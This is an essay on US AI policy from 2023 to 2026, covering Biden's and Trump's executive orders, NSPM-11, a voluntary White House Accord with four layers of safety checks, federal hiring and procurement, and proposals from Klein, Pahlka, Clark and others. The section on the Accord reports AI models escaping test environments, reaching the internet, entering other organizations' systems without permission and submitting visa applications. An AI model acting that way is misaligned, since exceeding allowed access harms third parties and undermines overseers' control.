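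PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls this a full circle completed in 17 months. That is roughly right about the politics, but Biden required companies to report their own test results, while Trump invited them to hand over the model. Officials who can try a model for a month will learn more than officials who read the company's summary. But they will learn nothing about a model if its developer declines to share it, and the Congressional Research Service lists refusal by a major developer among the possible gaps.

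The government went more than 16 months between the repeal and the new order with neither arrangement in place. METR's time horizon doubled about every five months in recent years, and at that rate it would have grown about tenfold over those months. The gap reflects a disagreement between Trump and Biden about how much the government should ask of AI companies, rather than slow procedure. Biden's reporting rule could have been kept without new staff, purchases or a vote, and ending it took a deliberate act.

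They may have disagreed less by June 2026. Some tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The White House said that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would chill speech and innovation. So the administration had come to accept that government should examine dangerous models early, at least for hacking risks, but it still wouldn't compel anyone to cooperate.

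It is hard to say what the country lost in those 16 months. Officials might have learned about Mythos somewhat sooner from test reports. But Anthropic announced the model's abilities itself and limited access to a small group of partners, which is much of what a regulator would have wanted. A less careful developer might not have done this voluntarily.

The order also told the Treasury Department and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing funds and that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. If the clearinghouse disappoints, it may look like another thing the government is unable to do, even though the White House and Congress could have funded it.

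### The institute and the memorandum

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute within days of Biden's order and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory and standards agency. NIST then made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models for testing before and after release. These agreements did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish the test results. They were voluntary, so Trump's repeal of Biden's order did not in itself end them.

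On October 24, 2024, Biden made the institute the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) told the Commerce Department to build "an enduring capability" to lead voluntary testing for risks such as hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems acting on their own. The Energy Department would handle nuclear risks.

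Biden had ordered this memorandum in his executive order a year earlier. The delay was damaging because it left the next administration with work it had not asked for. The memorandum gave officials 90 days to look for ways to speed up visa processing for applicants who work with sensitive technologies. That deadline fell on January 22, 2025, two days after Biden left office. Studies of the AI job market and of American competitiveness had 180 days, until late April. If the White House had finished the memorandum in six months instead of twelve, all of this work would have been due before the 2024 election.

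The memorandum nevertheless stayed in force for more than 16 months under Trump. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced the memorandum with his own, NSPM-11. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's version outdated and said it had burdened agencies' adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

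Critics and supporters of NSPM-11 describe a similar change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that NSPM-11 requires agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives them little information on how to do so (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*). Biden's memorandum had emphasized human rights, civil liberties and privacy.

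The two sides disagree about goals, though less than either suggests. Biden's memorandum also warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it was slow to use AI. NSPM-11, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Both presidents wanted the national security agencies to adopt AI quickly and keep it under control, but they differed on which aim should come first when the two conflicted.

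The changes probably made work harder for the government's testers, whichever president was right. In October 2024 the institute was to lead voluntary testing of advanced models. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the NSA director decides which models' hacking abilities need closer review, and the responsible departments consult NIST as one of several bodies. There is a good argument for having the NSA judge hacking, since it has the expertise and can work with classified information. But a testing office needs years to hire specialists and earn companies' trust, and within three years of its founding this one had a new name, a new emphasis and a smaller role in the main federal review.

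### The White House Accord

By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments. Anthropic eventually reported four cases in which Claude had reached the internet during testing and entered other organizations' systems without permission. On September 29, less than eight weeks after Meta's disclosure, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" in the name refers to AI in general, because Trump prefers that term.

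*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the problems it finds are fixed. An outside auditor then makes an independent assessment. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved.

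This is a sensible design, similar to the way large companies have their accounts audited. But the company hires the auditor, and the reports go to its own board. The Accord gives the government no right to see them. Trump called the document "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

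The Accord contained no dates. The administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on some with the companies on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
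| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies could meet all these deadlines without a completed audit, because they must hire an auditor by December 31 but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is even weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

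Some of the signers had already done part of this. OpenAI had employed Robinson for years to produce safety reports, and METR had just spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the early deadlines may require little more than formalizing existing work. The deadlines could matter more at a company that has done less, and a common minimum is worth having even if the leaders already exceed it.

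### Quick but voluntary

The last of these deadlines falls 124 days after the signing, about a twelfth of the four-year average for federal rulemaking. That counts against the argument that Washington can't respond to AI within months. Trump's response to Mythos was just as fast, even with the canceled ceremony, and both responses came from an administration that was initially hostile to AI regulation.

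But the Accord was quick largely because no agency had to write a rule, answer public comments or defend the result in court, and no legislator had to vote for it. It is evidence that a president can get leaders of six companies to sign a document, but not that the Commerce Department could now write a binding safety rule any faster than in 2023.

The Accord also doesn't show that the government lacked the power to do more. The Congressional Research Service notes that by July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, so the government could act quickly and forcefully against at least one company. It might have needed a law from Congress to impose all four layers of the Accord on six companies, but Trump didn't ask for one and said he preferred self-policing.

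After the State Department learned that a Claude model under test had submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report and fix any rogue behavior immediately. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It adopted a charter, commissioned a report from the president's science advisers and assigned Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches.

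Fear of what the government might do can lead companies to heed a warning that has no rule behind it. They had reason for that fear in 2026, because the Pentagon had moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and the administration had made the company suspend a model. This makes the voluntary commitments somewhat stronger than they look on paper, but also dependent on officials' moods. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the NSA director's discretion under the June order a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government turn the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. A published rule with definitions and a right of appeal would take longer to write but would protect companies from that. Some of the procedure that the abundance writers complain about exists to provide this protection.

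The claim that government is too slow is too broad. In 2026 the White House responded to AI within weeks, but it obtained promises rather than general obligations, mostly by choice. Making rulemaking four times as fast would not have changed the Accord, because nobody tried to make a rule. Faster rulemaking would matter if the task force recommended a rule when its 120 days run out in mid-February 2027. The Accord acknowledges that "laws or regulations" may eventually make sense, and turning its four layers into a binding rule would be a fair test of whether government can regulate AI fast enough to be useful.

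### Hiring, buying and using technology

Even a president who wants strict oversight needs people who can carry it out. In January 2024, ten weeks after Biden's order, Pahlka told a Senate committee that plenty of experienced technologists wanted to serve, but that hiring them could easily take nine months or longer (Pahlka 2024, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*).

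With a nine-month hiring process, someone who applied on the day Biden signed his AI order would have started work at the end of July 2024, less than six months before Trump repealed it. Faster hiring would have let the government learn more from the order, though it would not have prevented the repeal.

The process also selects people badly. Pahlka, citing data from the General Services Administration, said that 90% of job announcements open to the public relied only on a résumé review by a human resources generalist and the applicants' ratings of their own skills. Applicants who exaggerate will beat those who are honest about what they don't know, and a generalist has little chance of spotting the exaggeration. In June 2026, Trump ordered the federal personnel office to widen the hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists in the Tech Force program. That should bring in more candidates,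 but it won't by itself improve how agencies judge them.

The government also struggles to buy technology. Pahlka told the senators about Jez Humble, an early member of the federal software team 18F, who tried to purchase cloud computing. Its main advantage is that customers pay for what they use instead of guessing in advance, but the contracting officer could not request bids without a fixed quantity. They argued for more than two hours, until the officer explained that when the government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. Humble eventually got the cloud services, but it took far more work than it would have taken a private company, and the terms were worse.

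AI makes this problem worse because an agency that gives its staff coding agents can't know beforehand how much computing they will use, and the model it signs up for may be obsolete before the contract ends. Pahlka thinks the government knows how to buy finished software, though painfully slowly, but it needs a capability that keeps changing. She also said that few agencies could confidently claim sufficient rights to their own data, because contractors often control it. An agency without those rights may have to pay its old supplier before it can use anyone's AI.

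NSPM-11 gave the national security agencies 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to overhaul how they buy AI, according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). The memorandum also required an annual review of key guidance, a modest but useful defense against rules that outlive their purpose. It does not cover agencies that pay benefits or process tax returns.

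Pahlka was gloomier about government as a whole when she spoke to Schneider in ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*. She said AI had made software far cheaper to write, but basically the entire federal government and most states were not adapting. They still had contracts that paid for people to write code at the old cost, and some contractors were waiting for permission to use AI tools. She expected it to take decades for government to pay less for software. Her estimate is a guess, and she raises money for government reform, but it is plausible that existing contracts would delay savings, since a contractor who has already signed one has no reason to volunteer that the work now costs a tenth as much.

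Knowing how agencies perform without AI can change how one views caution about it. Pahlka told the Senate that one in six eligibility decisions for SNAP, the federal food assistance program, was substantively wrong, and that the rate was 44% when procedural errors were included. An AI that got one decision in ten wrong would improve on the existing system on average, though it could make most of its errors on one group of applicants or repeat the same mistake a million times. An agency that delays a tool until it is nearly perfect leaves people with a much less accurate process in the meantime.

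These figures are good evidence of inability, because no party wants the government to take nine months to hire a programmer or to buy computing the way it buys sandbags. But they date from early 2024, before DOGE cut staff and before the 2026 orders, so they describe the government Biden had when he tried to carry out his AI policy and may not describe the one Trump has now.

### New Jersey's 7,119 pages

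Pahlka's favorite example of accumulated rules is New Jersey's unemployment insurance program, which has 7,119 pages of active regulations. Reading them once, at three minutes a page, would take about nine full working weeks. In California, where the total was close to 10,000 pages, a claims processor with 17 years on the job kept calling himself "the new guy" because he was still learning it.

A program can normally get by with a few experts like him, but unemployment claims can rise ten- or twentyfold in a crisis, and the state can't train new processors in a week. If AI caused the sudden job losses that Klein discussed with Buchanan, the people who lost their jobs would apply to programs like these. This links old paperwork to AI more directly than most of the arguments about speed do, and it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

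Schneider estimated that mapping and simplifying the rules by hand would take tens of thousands of hours and suggested that AI could do 95% of the work. Pahlka agreed that the tools had arrived at the right time. But she had warned the Senate against using AI only to navigate the complexity, because a program could become so tangled that algorithms dealt with each other and no person could understand it. It would be better to use AI to propose a much shorter set of rules and then make those the law.

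Pahlka told Schneider that AI can rewrite a law but can't get it passed, and she thinks the political system is the binding constraint. She used to believe that a rule would go away once reformers showed how foolish it was. She now says that there are "constituencies for every dumb thing", since some people have built their business around the dysfunction. A government that leaves such rules in place may therefore still be capable of removing them.

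Other rules are slow on purpose. Pahlka said that legislators designed work requirements for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to make the system work badly so that fewer people would get benefits. Supporters of the requirements would say that they want recipients to work. An AI that processed the paperwork instantly would defeat the purpose Pahlka describes, and legislators who share that purpose might well respond by adding more paperwork.

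Schneider guessed, without having counted, that a reformer could fix about 80% of the regulations before reaching a real ideological dispute. Pahlka, who hadn't counted either, said she loved the number but wouldn't give one of her own, and warned that vested interests would defend parts of the 80% too. Pahlka has suggested that legislators set an agency a goal and let it choose the method, but she admits that they often can't, because they don't agree on the goal. One legislator may want a health program to keep people out of emergency rooms, while another wants it to hold down costs. They can still agree on a list of rules, which the agency then administers.

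Something similar may have happened with Trump's June order. People who wanted the government to have time to find dangerous flaws and people who feared any delay could both accept a 30-day voluntary review. Better pay and faster hiring would help the NSA use those 30 days well, but they would not settle what should happen when its testers find something alarming and the company still wants to release the model.

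## What the writers asked government to do

Near the end of his interview with Buchanan in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein said people kept telling him that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history was two or three years away. He would ask them what to do about it, and "then things get a little hazy." Apart from export controls on chips, nobody seemed able to name a policy on the scale of the change they predicted.

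Klein was most frustrated by the lack of plans for job losses. He wanted at least "some ideas on the shelf" in case the losses were severe, and he doubted that retraining was the answer, since displaced office workers can't all become nurses or plumbers. Buchanan shared his doubts. Buchanan was also wary of a universal basic income, because he thought people need something meaningful to do each day, paid or not, but he offered no alternative. Klein feared that Americans would blame the unemployed, because they like to believe that people control their own success. He thought the country had handled the loss of manufacturing jobs to China so badly that it helped elect Trump.

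In his defense, Buchanan said that one can see a technology coming without having a 14-point plan. That is true, but he had also been partly responsible for planning the government's response. He had the beginnings of a plan, in which export controls would slow China down and the United States could use its lead to work on safety. He also named decisions that the Trump administration would face, such as whether to make voluntary testing mandatory and whether to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but he didn't say how he would decide either question.

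Lee titled his column on the interview "Nobody knows what to do about AGI". He observed that many people were urging officials to treat AGI as a real prospect, and he asked what that would involve. Some people did have proposals, so the title is fair only in the sense that nobody had one proportionate to the forecast. Most of what the abundance writers have suggested since then is modest.

### Starting with present problems

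Klein gave his fullest list in *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025), a December episode of the podcast The Last Invention. He wanted government to test new systems, know what was going on inside the labs and keep Chinese spies out. But he didn't think there was "one true policy agenda sitting in somebody's cupboard", because too much was uncertain.

Klein was not confident that anyone would act on a bad test result. He said policymakers have three goals for AI: "Make it fast, make it safe, make it ours." Beating China takes priority, and many policymakers believe that AI will be safe only if America builds it first, so they tend to choose speed when it conflicts with caution. If he is right, officials would learn of a danger from better testing but be no more willing to delay a model.

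His next priority was tough limits on the AI products that children can use, with age verification, and strict accountability for companies whose products are meant for anyone under 18. Klein, who had told listeners nine months earlier that AGI was two to three years away, argued that a country unable to make rules for chatbots that befriend seven-year-olds won't manage to make any for extinction risks. He compared the country to a beginner at the gym, who should start with hand weights before attempting a record deadlift.

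The comparison only works if the beginner has years to train. Klein could assume this because he didn't believe in a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves itself into a superintelligence overnight or within months. He was more worried that people would hand over control through many small, sensible decisions, until in 20 to 40 years, or perhaps sooner, they no longer understood the systems running much of society. On this view AGI could still arrive in 2027, but the date would matter much less. It is also unclear how much the training would help. Learning to check users' ages doesn't teach officials to catch a model that is lying to its testers, although Congress might find its second AI law easier to pass than its first.

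Klein thought that early rules would also protect the industry. He predicted that the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI companies to move fast with little regulation, would in practice be a "decelerationist". As an example, he cited the Fukushima nuclear accident, which killed very few people but nearly halted nuclear power in Japan.

### People who can do the work

Testing and enforcement need skilled staff, so most of the other proposals depend on Pahlka's. She wants agencies to hire technologists quickly, based on demonstrated ability, and to stop buying software as if it were a fixed quantity of goods.

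In March 2025, Klein and Cowen argued on Conversations with Tyler about government staffing. Cowen pointed out that the image-generation company Midjourney had only eight people at the peak of its innovation, and thought a few officials directing AI could run large parts of the government. Klein wanted to see the AI working before anyone lost a job to it. He knew people at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who had recovered money for victims of scams, and he expected AI to make scams much easier just as the government was getting rid of the people who fought them.

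Cowen then asked whether Klein could support a foreign aid agency with 350 employees plus AGI, which would give away more money than before. Klein said he could imagine it, but somebody would still have to vaccinate people. He also noticed that AGI contributed very little in the example. The improvement came from a clear goal for foreign aid and a willingness to upend the bureaucracy to reach it, and a president could start on both without any AI. The same is true of much of the abundance agenda, so it is still worth pursuing if AGI comes late. It is therefore also hard to tell which reforms are preparation for AGI and which are old ideas with a new justification.

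### Workers who lose their jobs

By the time Klein interviewed Clark in February 2026, Clark had some ideas for policies government could keep ready. It could extend unemployment benefits for the occupations that AI hit hardest and support apprenticeships. If things got worse, it could create larger social programs or subsidize jobs in fields that needed people. Klein said he always found this answer depressing, because retraining programs have a poor record and the country has not been practicing how to run them.

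Clark replied that the most useful thing to give people is time. Workers who can afford a longer search are less likely to settle for a badly paid job. Klein objected that this works when a disruption is temporary, but AI would keep improving during the search. Someone might spend 18 months training for data center construction only to find that the demand had gone. Clark answered that the economy would be growing so fast that government could afford huge projects that create new jobs. That helps only if the growth arrives along with the job losses and government can collect a share of it. Anthropic (2026) notes in its Economic Policy Framework that output doubles while wages collapse in some economists' models. A government in that position would have to collect far more of its revenue from profits.

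Klein also thought a sudden shock might be easier to handle than a gradual one, because Congress responds to emergencies. (In March 2020, weeks into the pandemic, it added $600 a week to unemployment benefits.) He was more worried about a slow rise in unemployment among marketing graduates, whom people could blame for not working harder or going to a better school. That rise would barely show in national statistics. If marketing graduates made up 1% of the workforce and their unemployment rate tripled from 4% to 12%, the national rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

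This is a problem for any plan that relies on the national unemployment rate. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* matches its proposals to different levels of unemployment. At 10%, roughly the peak after the 2008 financial crisis, it prioritizes expanded unemployment insurance. If AI becomes a general substitute for human labor, the company wants policymakers to consider the pace of the rollout as well, for example by rewarding firms that manage displacement gradually. Preparing for several outcomes is sensible, and legislators could write the thresholds into law before anyone knows which outcome is coming. But unemployment among Klein's marketing graduates would never trigger a national threshold, so the law would also need thresholds for particular occupations.

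Anthropic also proposes wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If someone who earned $80,000 took a job at $50,000, insurance that covered half the gap would pay $15,000 a year for a limited period. Wage insurance encourages people to go back to work, but it doesn't help if there are no jobs to take.

The researcher Molly Kinder would offer wage insurance to older workers and make companies that cut young workers pay for white-collar apprenticeships. If good jobs became scarce, she would have government help create them. According to Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she rejects going straight to a universal basic income. She asks why anyone would keep policing the streets or staffing hospitals if everyone got a check big enough to replace a software engineer's salary. Her objection is strong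 against a payment that large, but not against a small one. If companies had to pay into her apprenticeship fund only when they laid people off, they could avoid the charge by not hiring young people, and the Banque de France has found weaker hiring.

### Deciding what AI is for

Klein complained to Clark that there was "zero agenda for public AI", meaning goals for AI that the public wants but the market won't pay for. He imagined a law that would have, for example, a health agency name 15 problems it wanted AI to solve, with $10 billion to $15 billion in prizes for solving them. When he asked whether this would change Anthropic's priorities, Clark said he didn't think so. That isn't surprising, since each prize would average at most $1 billion, a small fraction of Anthropic's annual revenue.

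Clark said the obstacle was AI companies' limited staff time rather than money. Companies prefer to spend that time where somebody will use the result, and much of the public sector isn't set up to adopt new technology, so he wanted government to guarantee a "path to implementation". He gave the modest example of a medical advice line, where nurses ask worried parents a long series of routine questions and AI could take over much of that work. He also praised Genesis, an Energy Department program in which government scientists work with AI labs to speed up research. He guessed that it would have results to show in a year or two, and he wanted ten more like it.

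Klein had told Cowen, as he told Buchanan, that government should prepare drug testing for a flood of new candidates. During the pandemic he had talked to scientists working on a vaccine against all coronaviruses, who spent much of their time looking for monkeys to test it on. He contrasted this with Operation Warp Speed, the federal program for COVID vaccines, in which officials looked for shortages of supplies like vials before those shortages could delay the rollout. Cowen agreed that the Food and Drug Administration might need more people, as long as other agencies had fewer.

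This proposal fits AGI better than most of the abundance agenda does, because the bottleneck gets worse as AI improves. AI may also create bottlenecks. Clark said that some of Anthropic's customers had greatly reduced the time they need to prepare documents for new drug candidates. Klein mentioned a tool that reads the plans for a nearby development and writes sophisticated legal challenges to it. Neighbors who could not afford a law firm to fight an apartment building could use it to object on every possible ground. AI could therefore slow construction in a city that leaves its permitting rules unchanged.

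### Slowing AI down

Klein spoke in favor of slowing AI in March 2023. In December 2025, he told The Last Invention that he didn't think stopping progress was possible, plausible "or even necessarily desirable". He said in *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* that people were left with the "imperfect, messy work" of dealing with problems as they came up.

Clark didn't offer a more definite plan when Thompson interviewed him in March 2026. When Thompson pressed him on the nuclear comparison, he called for a "much larger societal conversation" about how to govern AI. That is a reasonable start if AGI is decades away, but the conversation has no deadline and nobody in charge.

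Slowing down became a more mainstream idea in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and the break-ins by AI agents. Amodei called for a more moderate pace, but Trump refused because he wanted to stay ahead of China. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls from that year. Between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending partly on the wording. That gives politicians some public support for acting, but people who agree that AI is moving too fast may still disagree about who should slow down, or by how much.

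Matthew Yglesias had mostly resisted the urge to make AI the main subject of his writing, although he had interviewed Piper about AI safety as early as March 2021. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, published on September 14, Yglesias (2026) tried to give the right "order of operations" for preventing a "reckless sprint" to recursive self-improvement. He wanted to explain to the general public why most worried AI workers stay in their jobs, and to tell those workers what he thought they should do. He wasn't trying to persuade people who doubted the danger.

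The order matters because if companies agree to slow down before anyone can check on them, the honest ones fall behind and the agreement may collapse. The pacing proposal in Smith's newsletter partly addresses this by calling for the means to slow down to be built before anyone decides whether to use them, while the plan in AI 2040 relies on governments checking on each other.

### Two years or twenty

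A simple test of these proposals is whether they would work if AGI came in two years and still be worth doing if it took twenty. The answers below are rough judgments because most of the proposals have no budget or draft law.

| Proposal | Time it needs | If AGI came in two years | If it took twenty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and oversight | Two years or more for a new kind of test | Useful where tests already exist | Worth doing |
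| Faster hiring and better procurement | Months for special cases, years across government | A small benefit | Worth doing even without AGI |
| Rules for children's AI products | Perhaps a year or two | Little effect on the larger dangers | Worth doing |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Weeks to pass in an emergency, longer to pay out | A stopgap | Worth having ready |
| Retraining and apprenticeships | A year or more for each worker | Likely to prepare people for the wrong jobs | Useful if the programs improve |
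| Public goals for AI | A year or two for first results | Some early benefit | Worth doing |
| More capacity to test drugs | Several years | Late, but badly needed | Worth doing |
| Slowing development | Weeks if a few companies comply, years for a treaty | Potentially the most valuable | Costly, with little to gain at first |

Nearly everything on the list is worth doing even if AGI takes twenty years, but much less of it would be ready in two. The measures that would be ready are mostly ones government can carry out with systems it already has, such as paying people more through existing unemployment programs. Even those could fail, as California's backlog of unemployment claims in 2020 showed.

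Slow measures can still be useful if AGI arrives before they are finished. Unless its arrival is a catastrophe, patients will still be waiting for drugs and agencies will still be short of people who understand AI. Reforms that take five years are a poor defense against a sudden loss of control over AI, but they may be what the country needs if AGI is disruptive but manageable.

### Whether they believe their own forecasts

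A reader might object that people who really expected AGI in two years would ask for more than age checks and better hiring, so perhaps these writers don't quite believe it. Yglesias describes the same intuition about people who work on AI. Most of the public assumes that nobody would help build a technology they thought might kill everyone. Coxon's resignation persuaded so many people because he acted as they would expect someone with his beliefs to act.

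Cowen has posed a financial version of the challenge, asking people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that they mostly advise him to buy. They told him to invest in Nvidia, for example, which paid off well. They expect AI to become enormously powerful, and a bet on that can pay out long before any disaster. Their advice is good evidence that they believe in rapid progress, but it can't show whether they believe in the danger, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

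The objection applies more strongly to Klein. In March 2025 he said the people predicting AGI within two to three years were right, but he told Buchanan he found it hard to "mentally live in the world of it". By December he said AI had not yet caused an explosion in productivity, so "we're not going to legislate or work from that theory". He described his views as "soft and fluid". His proposals fit that uncertainty better than they fit his introduction to the Buchanan interview.

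The best reply is that uncertainty favors measures that are good in either case. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a strategy based on this idea from the research organization RAND. Because nobody knows how the next few years will go, RAND wants the United States to keep its options open by spending money now on safety research, regulatory expertise, emergency plans and ways to verify international agreements. Clark compares the current American approach to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

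The strength of this reply depends on how likely AGI is to arrive soon. Suppose, using invented scores, that slowing AI gains 10 points if AGI is two years away but loses 3 if it is twenty years away, while better testing gains 4 points if AGI is near and 2 if it is far. Someone who gives the near date a 30% chance should prefer testing, by 2.6 points to 0.9. At 60%, slowing AI scores higher, by 4.8 to 3.2, and the two are equal at about 45%. Any similar set of scores has a point at which a cautious package stops being the better choice. RAND's analysis likewise favors buying time and building defenses if the danger is close. A government can do both, unless they compete for the same votes in Congress.

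Uncertainty therefore justifies modest proposals from someone who thinks AGI may well be near, but not from someone who is nearly sure of it. Amodei is nearly sure, and he gives a different reason for modest proposals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay with the same title as his company's proposals, Amodei (2026) writes that safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and data about jobs. He concedes that these measures were "not enough", but says they "felt like all that was possible" while most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary consumer product.

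That explanation is fair for a company trying to get a bill through Congress. It works less well for columnists and podcast hosts, who can propose measures that don't have the votes yet. In 2023, Klein himself advised worried experts to have detailed proposals ready before something went wrong. By that standard, the writers should have some proposals ready that are big enough for a two-year timeline.
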